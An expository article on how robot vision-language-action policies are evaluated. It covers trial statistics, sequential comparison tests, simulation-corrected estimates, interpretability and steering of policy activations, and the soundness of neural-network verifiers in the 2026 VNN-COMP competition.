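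Moving to a new site can have a similar effect. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports trials of an arm that puts a battery in a box, takes headphones off a stand and closes a laptop. One policy succeeded in 80 of 90 runs (95% interval 81% to 94%) with camera placements it had seen in training, but in 48 of 90 (53%) with new placements. With the paper's own training method, the drop was smaller, from 79 successes to 67.

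If engineers know how much more common each condition is at the new site, they can reweight the old trials much as importance sampling does. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, cites several extensions of conformal prediction to shifted data. But reweighting cannot replace trials in conditions that never occurred before. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore studies how to choose the most informative combinations of camera view, table height and object position within a limit of 100 real trials.

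### How many trials large policies get

Developers usually evaluate a vision-language-action model by giving it a task and counting its successes over a small number of trials. In *PhAIL*, a benchmark from the company Positronic Robotics, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals of 0% to 28% for no successes in ten trials, 24% to 76% for five, and 72% to 100% for ten. *HAF-VLA* (2026), which tests policies for a humanoid robot ten times per task, publishes such intervals and warns readers not to treat them as evidence of significant differences.

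Vincent and colleagues developed a method in 2024 for finding the highest valid lower limit on a success rate from few trials. They tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, in two settings that differed from its training. The policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when there were other objects on the table, none of them red, so its success rate in that setting was at least 64% with 95% confidence. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another red object was in view, which gave a lower limit of 3.5%. A user who needs a success rate of at least 60% could accept the policy only in the first setting.

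Simulated tests by Vincent and colleagues show why these trials are necessary. Changing the colours of the can and the floor badly hurt a policy that moves the can, but changing the colour of a cube had little effect on one that lifts it. They could not explain the difference.

### Is the new policy better?

Comparing two policies takes more trials than bounding the performance of one, because both results are uncertain. Testers are also tempted to check the score after every trial and stop as soon as the new policy looks clearly ahead. With an ordinary significance test, each extra check raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real improvement.

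*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that lets testers check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. In one experiment, a robot folded towels with two versions of a policy, one trained for longer than the other. Over 50 trials each, one version succeeded 92% of the time and the other 56%, and the new test could have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per version. Smaller gaps were much harder to detect. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76 of 100 trials and a policy called Octo did so in 68, which left the comparison undecided. If those were the true success rates, the testers would need to allow for about 500 trials per policy.

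A later test from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, the score is multiplied by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' results, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a stake chosen before the pair is run. With $\xi = 0.5$, the score grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop whenever it gets there. Eight wins without a loss are enough.

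The test accepts fractional results, so a partly finished task can receive partial credit. On five real tasks with a total limit of 500 trials, it used 286 trials and reached a decision on four tasks. The 2025 test, which counts only complete successes, used 376 trials and reached a decision on two.

Arkhangelskiy instead records how long each success takes. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rates takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object. Comparing the full distributions of completion times distinguished the policies in two pairs with 25 to 30 runs of each policy on each object. The two best policies remained tied, and the better of them took about seven times as long as a person operating the same robot.

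Ranking many policies is harder still, because the permitted risk of error has to cover every pair, and seven policies form 21 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials by up to half by reassigning each settled pair's share of that risk to the pairs still open. On RoboArena, a benchmark for which evaluators at many sites test policies on real robots, it could not separate the best five of seven policies from one another after 5,106 evaluations. RoboArena's own leaderboard method always produces a full ranking. In a comparison of four policies, the policy it ranked first was one that *AnyRank*, using all the available data, placed second at 90% confidence.

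These trials measure usefulness far better than safety. Badithela and colleagues drew on more than 7,000 runs in all. Even if a single policy had completed 7,000 runs without a dangerous event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such events would still be about one in 2,300 runs.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, but the precise result they give may answer only a narrow question. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five popular simulated benchmarks. For one of them, LIBERO, the published scores were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed records. Another, CALVIN, starts its blocks in the same positions in every test. Moving the blocks within the range used in training lowered one policy's average from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out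 of five.

In their 2025 paper, Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run the policy both on the robot and in simulation under matching conditions, then add many simulated runs. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S'_j}_{\text{simulated average}}.$$

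Here $Y_i$ and $S_i$ are the real and simulated scores in matching conditions, and $S'_j$ are the scores from the extra simulated runs. If the simulated average is 80% and the robot scores ten points lower than the simulator in the matched trials, the estimate is 70%.

They tested this on a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, using other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 real objects, each tried in five positions, and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide on average. The real trials alone gave a width of 0.187. The researchers estimate that adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for the narrower interval by about a quarter.

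Running more simulations cannot remove the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from the 60 matched objects. In a test of another policy, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 extra simulated runs. When the real and simulated scores were almost uncorrelated, the method did no better than real trials alone, though its intervals remained valid.

Some developers now replace the physics simulator with a world model, a neural network that generates video of what the robot's actions would cause, but the evidence for these models is mixed. In *AnyRank*, a world model's scores for six RoboArena policies had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for another world model, also with six RoboArena policies and a total of 540 evaluations. A correlation across six policies depends heavily on how much they differ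 in quality. The second model also received the sequence of actions for each run. If those actions came from the real runs, the policy had already reacted to what the robot's cameras saw, and the model only had to predict the outcome from actions that a developer wouldn't have without doing the real run.

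## What does looking inside the network add?

Trials show how often a policy fails, but rarely why. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged where the bowl is, or closed the gripper too early. Both failures look the same on video, but a developer would fix them differently. To tell them apart, researchers examine the numbers the network computes between its input and output.

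### Which inputs mattered?

The simplest explanation of an output is its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. For the braking controller $u = 2\max(0,\, 1 + v - d)$ at 1.5 m and 1 m/s, the gradient is −2 for distance and +2 for speed, so the robot would brake harder if it were slightly closer or moving slightly faster. A camera network has a gradient for every pixel, and a program can display these gradients as a heat map over the image, called an attribution map or saliency map. A bright patch on a pallet is evidence that small changes to those pixels would change the output for this image.

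At 3 m the robot doesn't brake, and both gradients are zero. The map therefore shows the distance as unimportant, even though the robot keeps rolling because of the distance. A method called integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. At a baseline of 1 m and 1 m/s, the command is 2 m/s². The gradient for the distance is −2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is −1. Multiplying this average by the 2 m difference gives an attribution of −2 for the distance, which accounts for the whole drop in the command. The attribution for the speed is zero. With a baseline of 4 m, however, both attributions would be zero.

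A map can look sensible and still contain no information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed the same. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With integrated gradients, the randomisation scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map.

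An engineer might therefore present a heat map that outlines the pallet as evidence that the network relies on the pallet, even though an edge detector would outline it too.

Researchers still disagree about how to test these maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the randomisation with LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of the image instead of single pixels. On two classifiers, the ranking of the pixels changed, but the maps' structure stayed similar, with a correlation of about 0.86, because the patches follow outlines in the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass the test and still be uninformative for the task.

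Another test deletes the highlighted pixels and checks whether the output changes. But *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that an image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. The hole itself may therefore change the output, even if the network did not rely on the deleted pixels.

### Explanations with a proof

Unlike a heat map, a formal explanation comes with a proof. For a given input, it is a set of values that, when held fixed, guarantee the same decision however the other values vary within their permitted ranges.

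Suppose the distance ranges from 0 to 3 m and the speed from 0 to 1 m/s, and the decision is whether to brake. At 0.5 m the robot brakes at every permitted speed, because $1 + v - 0.5$ is at least 0.5. The distance alone is therefore a formal explanation. At 1.5 m and 1 m/s, the explanation needs both values, since the controller would not brake if the speed were zero or the distance were 3 m. At 3 m the distance alone explains why the robot doesn't brake, but the gradient didn't show this.

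To find such a set, a program frees one input at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the input stays free. Otherwise, including when the verifier times out, the program fixes the input again. Timeouts may make the explanation larger than necessary, but it is still correct. Freeing the inputs in a different order may give a smaller set, and finding the smallest possible one can require checking many combinations.

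Even the simple procedure needs one query for each input value. A MetaRoom image has 5,376 colour values, so at 100 seconds per query a single explanation would take more than six days. Formal explanations are therefore most practical for controllers with few inputs.

If a formal explanation for braking contains no pixels from the pallet, the network would have braked whatever those pixels had shown, and the engineer has found a wrong cue. An explanation that does contain pallet pixels is less informative, since a pixel may be included only because the verifier considered images that no camera could record.

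Engineers can also use an explanation to write a specification. The explanation at 0.5 m suggests that speed doesn't matter when the obstacle is near. An engineer could turn this into the requirement that the robot brakes at every distance below 1 m. A verifier can prove that this controller meets that requirement.

### Counting active neurons

Testers also look inside networks to judge whether they have tested them enough. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. It is modelled on code coverage, which reaches 100% as soon as the network runs once. Even a full set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks.

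But a single test at 1.5 m and 1 m/s activates the braking controller's only neuron, so coverage reaches 100% without a test of the start at 0.1 m, from which the robot crashes. Larger networks can have the same problem. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons, and reports that testers can still find unusual behaviour after coverage reaches 100%.

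Researchers responded with finer measures. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another adapts a criterion from aviation software and checks whether a change of sign in one neuron changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that computes six such measures and applies it to networks including the taxiing network TaxiNet.

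A stricter coverage measure is useful only if satisfying it exposes more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests specifically to raise neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were biased towards certain answers.

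Surprise adequacy measures how much a test input differs from the training data. This can help testers choose unusual cases, but like coverage, it gives no failure rate.

### Reading a robot's policy

Vision-language-action models are too large for verifiers, so researchers look for recognisable quantities in the models' activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the policy runs. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to recorded runs to predict a known quantity. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to four policies. On data not used for fitting, the probes accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position. They were much less accurate at predicting the robot's next movement.

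A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could identify with over 99% accuracy, from a policy's activations, which kind of instruction it had received. Yet when they instructed one of the policies, the 3-billion-parameter π0.5, *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 simulated runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction.

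The policy makes some use of language. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 91% to 32% on tasks where the scene gave strong clues to the goal, and from 93% to 6% where the scene was ambiguous.

### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a policy uses an internal quantity by changing that quantity and watching what the robot does. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output. Because these policies are built on language models, the researchers could translate that list into the words it makes most likely. They picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up" and held them at a high value while the policy ran.

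They applied this to OpenVLA in simulation, where the "fast" neurons made the gripper move 28% farther on average than the "slow" ones. They also tested the policy π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm, with ten runs per setting. The "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower than usual, while the "high" neurons made little difference. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, so the effect of the "low" neurons probably came from their meaning.

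The speed test on the same arm is weaker evidence. The "slow" neurons shortened the movements the network commanded, but the robot carried out only the unmodified commands, which let the researchers compare all versions on the same run. They had also trained the policy on demonstrations at several heights and speeds, so the neurons may only have selected among movements it had already learned.

Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to decide how large a change to make. If the probe has weights $W$ and currently estimates $\hat\xi$, the smallest shift in the activations that brings the estimate to a target $\xi$ is

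$$(\xi - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if the weights are 3 and 4 and both activations are 1, the estimate is 7. Increasing the activations by 0.6 and 0.8 respectively raises it to 12. A test of this approach with π0.5 on a physical arm used 50 runs per method for each task.

| Desired choice | Unmodified policy | Changed prompt | Method of Häon and colleagues | Method of Buurmeijer and colleagues |
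|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects on a real robot are large, but 50 correct choices in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety. The formula sets only the probe's estimate, and the arm still grasped the mug by the rim in a quarter of the runs. In a simulated test that limited how high the arm lifted an object, clipping the commands also worked well. Changing the activations is more useful for choices such as the one between a banana and a fork, which a simple limit on the commands can't express.

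### Features nobody asked for

A probe finds only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions in the activations, called features, so that a sum of a few of them approximates the activations at any moment. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to π0.5 and OpenVLA and judged 95 of 120 sampled features interpretable. One feature normally became active just before a grasp. When they strengthened it in simulation, the arm hovered above the object without picking it up.

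Most features were specific to particular training scenes. An automatic classifier, fitted to 30 hand-labelled features per dataset, classed 89% to 99.6% of features as scene-specific, depending on the model and its training data. Many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect on the robot.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of scene-specific features comes partly from averaging the activations over the whole input. They analysed each part of the input separately and kept a feature's name only if it held on new runs. In OpenVLA, they forced on one motion feature at a time. For 12 of the 14, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm the wrong way. Forcing on the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature affects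 the motion, but an engineer who relied on its name would have steered the robot the wrong way.

They also used the named features to raise an alarm during failing runs. They scored the alarm by how reliably it ranks failed runs above successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For π0.5 in simulation it scored 0.991, while an alarm based on all the activations instead of the named features scored 0.988. On a physical arm, it scored only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, and neither score was clearly better than chance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of the failure.

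### Finding a cause and ruling one out

Changing a network's activations can have a large effect on a robot's behavior and still leave the cause uncertain. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and used them to replace its activations during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. On a physical UR10e arm, this happened in 26 of 26 runs when they transferred activations in one direction between tasks, and in 18 of 26 in the other. It almost never happened when they injected random values or nothing. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs.

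The researchers conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace, which would explain why such policies often fail when somebody moves an object slightly. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the part that generates movements, so the result is close to replaying the recorded commands. Without the overwriting, the same policy reached for the object's new position.

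Showing that a policy lacks some behaviour is harder still. Removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the cases that Grant and colleagues tested, probably because several features carry the same information. So an engineer who removes a feature linked to a dangerous movement can't assume that the movement is gone. Finding no such feature is also weak evidence that the movement is absent, because the features found depend on the method, as the disagreement between Swann and Ahmed shows.

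Supporters of this research can reply that nobody can prove much about a policy with billions of parameters, so examining its activations may be the only way to learn why it fails. This argument is strongest for cases like the gripper, where two causes produce the same movement. But experiments on behaviour can also uncover causes. Grant and colleagues did not need the activations to discover that π0.5 carries out tasks it has been told not to do.

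Diagnosing failures from a network's internal features is also still unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model describe each failure from the record of active features. It named the right type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. For now, such a diagnosis is best treated as a hypothesis, which an engineer can test by moving the bowl and running more trials or, if the network is small enough, by writing the suspected cue as a specification and checking it with a verifier.

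## Can the verifier's answer itself be trusted?

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they can be wrong like any others. Even after a verifier reports "proved" for the braking controller, the robot may violate the specification for one of four reasons:

- The verifier has a bug, so its proof is invalid.
- The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds them.
- The verifier interpreted the specification differently from the engineer who wrote it.
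- The network on the robot differs from the one in the file that the verifier analysed.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
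| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted handwritten digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generator with distance estimator |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals include both false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample. The second kind of error is much less dangerous, and Agate's errors seem to be mostly of that kind. Agate received 661 penalties on the sentence-classifier benchmark, where 662 properties fail. Agate's developer told Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug had corrupted the counterexamples it printed, and has since fixed the bug.

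The table may also miss false proofs. Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems in advance, so the organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and second-placed α,β-CROWN reported 123. The α,β-CROWN team warns that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because it leaves out problems with easily found counterexamples. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its perfect score isn't good evidence of that. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark, and the result turned out to be unsound.

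### Problems with known answers

To test a verifier properly, somebody has to know the answer beforehand. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created such problems by training networks with hidden mistakes:

1. They picked a random input and its correct label, then a second input near the edge of the allowed range around it.
2. They trained the network to misclassify the second input by a small margin. At the same time, they kept attacking the network and training it to answer correctly on the inputs that the attacks found.
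3. They ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and discarded every planted counterexample that it found.

Researchers hid 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Both tools used the same library to compute bounds, and that library assumed that the patches lie side by side without overlaps or gaps. It gave no warning when a network broke this assumption. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks, and the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs.

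The pooling bug also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. SuperSimple builds on the same library, so a bug in that library could lead three tools to the same wrong answer.

VNN-COMP now includes a version of SoundnessBench. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, all its properties were false, so any reported proof indicated a bug. In 2026, the benchmark had 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one. It ranked below Vibecheck, which gave 53 correct answers and none wrong.

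In SAT ReLU, the benchmark of networks that encode logical formulas, the property fails if the formula can be satisfied and holds if it can't, so the correct answers are known from logic. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, generated 50 formulas of each kind. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. But these networks contain only fully connected ReLU layers, so they could not have exposed the pooling bug.

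### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic. A robot's computer typically stores each number in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and rounds the result of every operation.

Suppose the specification requires the braking controller $u = 2\max(0,\,1+v-d)$ to command at least 0.8 m/s² for distances up to 1 m and speeds of at least 0.4 m/s. In exact arithmetic, the controller meets this specification, and its weakest command, at $d = 1$ and $v = 0.4$, is exactly 0.8. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1 + 0.4$ rounds to about 1.39999998, so the command comes out as 0.79999995 and the specification fails. If the program computes $1 - d$ first and then adds $v$, there is no rounding error at this point and the specification holds.

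A shortfall this small makes no difference to the braking, but it matters when the network chooses between options, such as turning left or right, because a tiny change near the boundary can reverse the choice. Rounding errors also accumulate. For a sum of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the standard worst-case limit on the error is about 0.06, although typical errors are far smaller. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can make networks fail even after a verifier has proved them robust.

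The simplest protection against rounding error is a margin. If a verifier proves that the exact command is always at least 0.81, an error of 0.00000005 cannot bring it below 0.8. The engineer still needs to bound the total rounding error, which is harder for a deep network than for a single neuron.

Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also make its answer wrong, because an upper limit that is rounded down may no longer be an upper limit. A verifier can guard against this by rounding upper limits up and lower limits down, or by widening the limits to allow for the error. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't say the same of its GPU mode. The early-stage verifier *ny*, from alabsystems, computes limits on its own rounding error and checks every counterexample by running the network on it before reporting it.

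### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also makes competitions hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property that holds exactly can fail once the limits are relaxed. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both would be right under the rules.

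In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the specified region, with no tolerance. They then ran the network on it with fixed software and judged the output in one of three ways:

- If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If it does so only with a tolerance of up to 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.
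- Otherwise, the tool that reported the violation loses points.

The tolerance helps on SAT ReLU, for example, where a counterexample needs every input to be exactly 0 or 1 so that the second output, $y_2$, is zero. If a search stops at 0.99999 instead of 1 for one input, $y_2$ is 0.00001, which is within the tolerance. If it stops at 0.999, $y_2$ is 0.001, which is outside the tolerance, and the tool loses points.

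The organisers call the rule a compromise because their reference run also rounds. In the braking example, a run that adds $1 + v$ first would give 0.79999995 and confirm a violation, even though the property holds in exact arithmetic. A tool with a mathematically correct proof would then lose 150 points. Using the same software each time makes the verdicts reproducible, but a different program or processor might still give a different verdict.

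### A specification read differently

A verifier can also prove something other than what the engineer meant. Suppose the braking network expects distances in centimetres, but the engineer writes the specification in metres. A range of 0 to 1, meant as the last metre before the obstacle, then covers only the last centimetre, and the verifier correctly proves a nearly useless property. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the difference between a property of the real problem and the corresponding statement about a network's raw inputs.

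The VNN-LIB file format, which VNN-COMP uses, can also cause misunderstandings because the engineer describes a counterexample instead of the desired property. To require a command of at least 1 m/s², the engineer asks the verifier to look for a command below 1. If a tool treats "below 1" as "at most 1", it reports a violation when the command is exactly 1, which the requirement allows.

The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no precise syntax or standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed in what they accepted. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, strict types and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a version in the new format, though some tools used the old one when they couldn't parse something.

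### The network that runs on the robot

The verifier usually analyses a file exported from the training software, while the robot runs a program built from the same network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the file and the program can differ. Some exporters record only the operations used in one sample run. If the controller has a separate branch of code that applies full braking below 0.3 m, and the sample run starts at 2 m, the exported file may not contain that branch. Errors in preprocessing, or in how the program pads the edges of an image, can also change what the network computes without causing a crash.

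A proof about a network doesn't cover a quantised version of it. Developers often quantise networks to save memory and energy, replacing the weights with less precise numbers such as 8-bit integers. If 256 values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they are about 0.008 apart, so each weight can be off by up to 0.004. A neuron with 100 inputs of size 1 could then be off by almost 0.4, far more than ordinary rounding would cause.

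An engineer can verify the quantised network directly. The traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP are an extreme case of quantisation, and no tool completed a proof for them. The engineer can also prove that the outputs of the original and quantised networks never differ by more than a certain amount, then prove the original safe with a larger margin. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes such a comparison easier to state because one specification can refer to several networks.

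Compilers and hardware add smaller differences. A compiler may merge operations or reorder a sum to make the program faster, and a GPU splits a sum among many processors. *TAO* (2025) lists these effects and variations in scheduling as reasons the same network can give slightly different results. Software that always adds in the same order avoids some of this variation, but it is harder to build and runs more slowly. *TAO* instead accepts each operation's result if it falls within a calculated tolerance.

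*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers that bound only the full-precision model verify the wrong thing. The most direct alternative is to verify the program that the robot runs, including its number formats and the order of its operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies this approach with general-purpose software verifiers and reports that earlier attempts had mixed results. The approach also makes verification harder, because the verifier must account for every rounding step.

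### Proofs that another program can check

Proving that a verifier has no bugs would remove the first of these worries, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature verifier. It is more practical to have the verifier record its reasoning so that a much smaller program can check it.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. Checking a proof requires a longer record, called a certificate. For example, the two-neuron network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, is required to satisfy $y \le 2.5$. Branch and bound split this problem into three cases. For each case, the certificate lists the input limits to use and a multiplier for each limit.

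| Case | Output | Limits and multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2 \le 0$ | $y \le \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1$ | $\tfrac12$ of $x_1 \le 1$, $\tfrac12$ of $-x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1-x_2 \le 0$ | $y = x_1+x_2$ | 1 of $x_1 \le 1$, 1 of $x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1-x_2 \ge 0$ | $y = 2x_1$ | 2 of $x_1 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |

The checker multiplies, adds and compares each result with 2.5. It also has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the line used in the first case lies above the ReLU. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

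*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. If rounding leads the verifier to a wrong conclusion in some case, the check of that case fails and the user gets a warning. But Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program that could contain bugs and rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of the Farkas lemma.

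The main drawback of certificates is their size. A search that ends in a million cases needs a certificate with a million lists of multipliers. No known method gives a short certificate for every true property, and finding one would settle a major open problem in computer science. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing facts the verifier derived during its search but didn't need for the proof. The method shrank certificates by 37% to 82% and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

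More reliable checking also tends to be slower. An earlier version of the Imandra checker, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets the user save time by using data structures that nobody has proved correct or accepting parts of the certificate without checking them. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check.

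Producing certificates can also prevent a verifier from using some of its faster methods. One such method replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original, but existing proof-producing tools don't support it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include all of the original's. The researchers use CORA to build the smaller network and Marabou to produce proofs, and describe the work as in progress.

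A valid certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but it covers only the network and specification in the files. It cannot be used to detect that the engineer confused metres with centimetres, or that the robot runs a quantised version of the network.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

TorchLean is a framework designed to keep a network, its specification and its proof together in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A small core program in Lean checks every step of a proof. A developer defines the network in Lean and uses the same definition to run it, train it and compute bounds, so there is no need to export the network to a separate verifier. TorchLean can also import networks from other software and check CROWN-style certificates that outside verifiers produce.

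The same network definition can use exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so whoever writes a proof has to state which arithmetic it covers. The definition also includes the sizes of the network's layers, so Lean rejects a network whose consecutive layers have incompatible sizes.

The guarantee does not cover the ordinary, unverified code that TorchLean can use to run networks faster on a GPU. George and colleagues mark this code explicitly, so users can see which part of the system the proof leaves out. If a robot ran the network on a different chip with a different compiler, the proof would not cover those either.

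### A verifier written by an AI assistant

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the coding assistant Claude Code to make Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. They describe Vibecheck as "vibe-coded", which usually means that a developer accepts code from an AI assistant without reading all of it.

In the regular track, Vibecheck completed 1,947 proofs and found 1,161 counterexamples, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. It had the highest score on SoundnessBench, where it left seven of the 60 problems undecided instead of answering them incorrectly. Several verifiers that research groups have developed over many years have worse records, so there is little reason to assume that AI-written verifiers are less sound.

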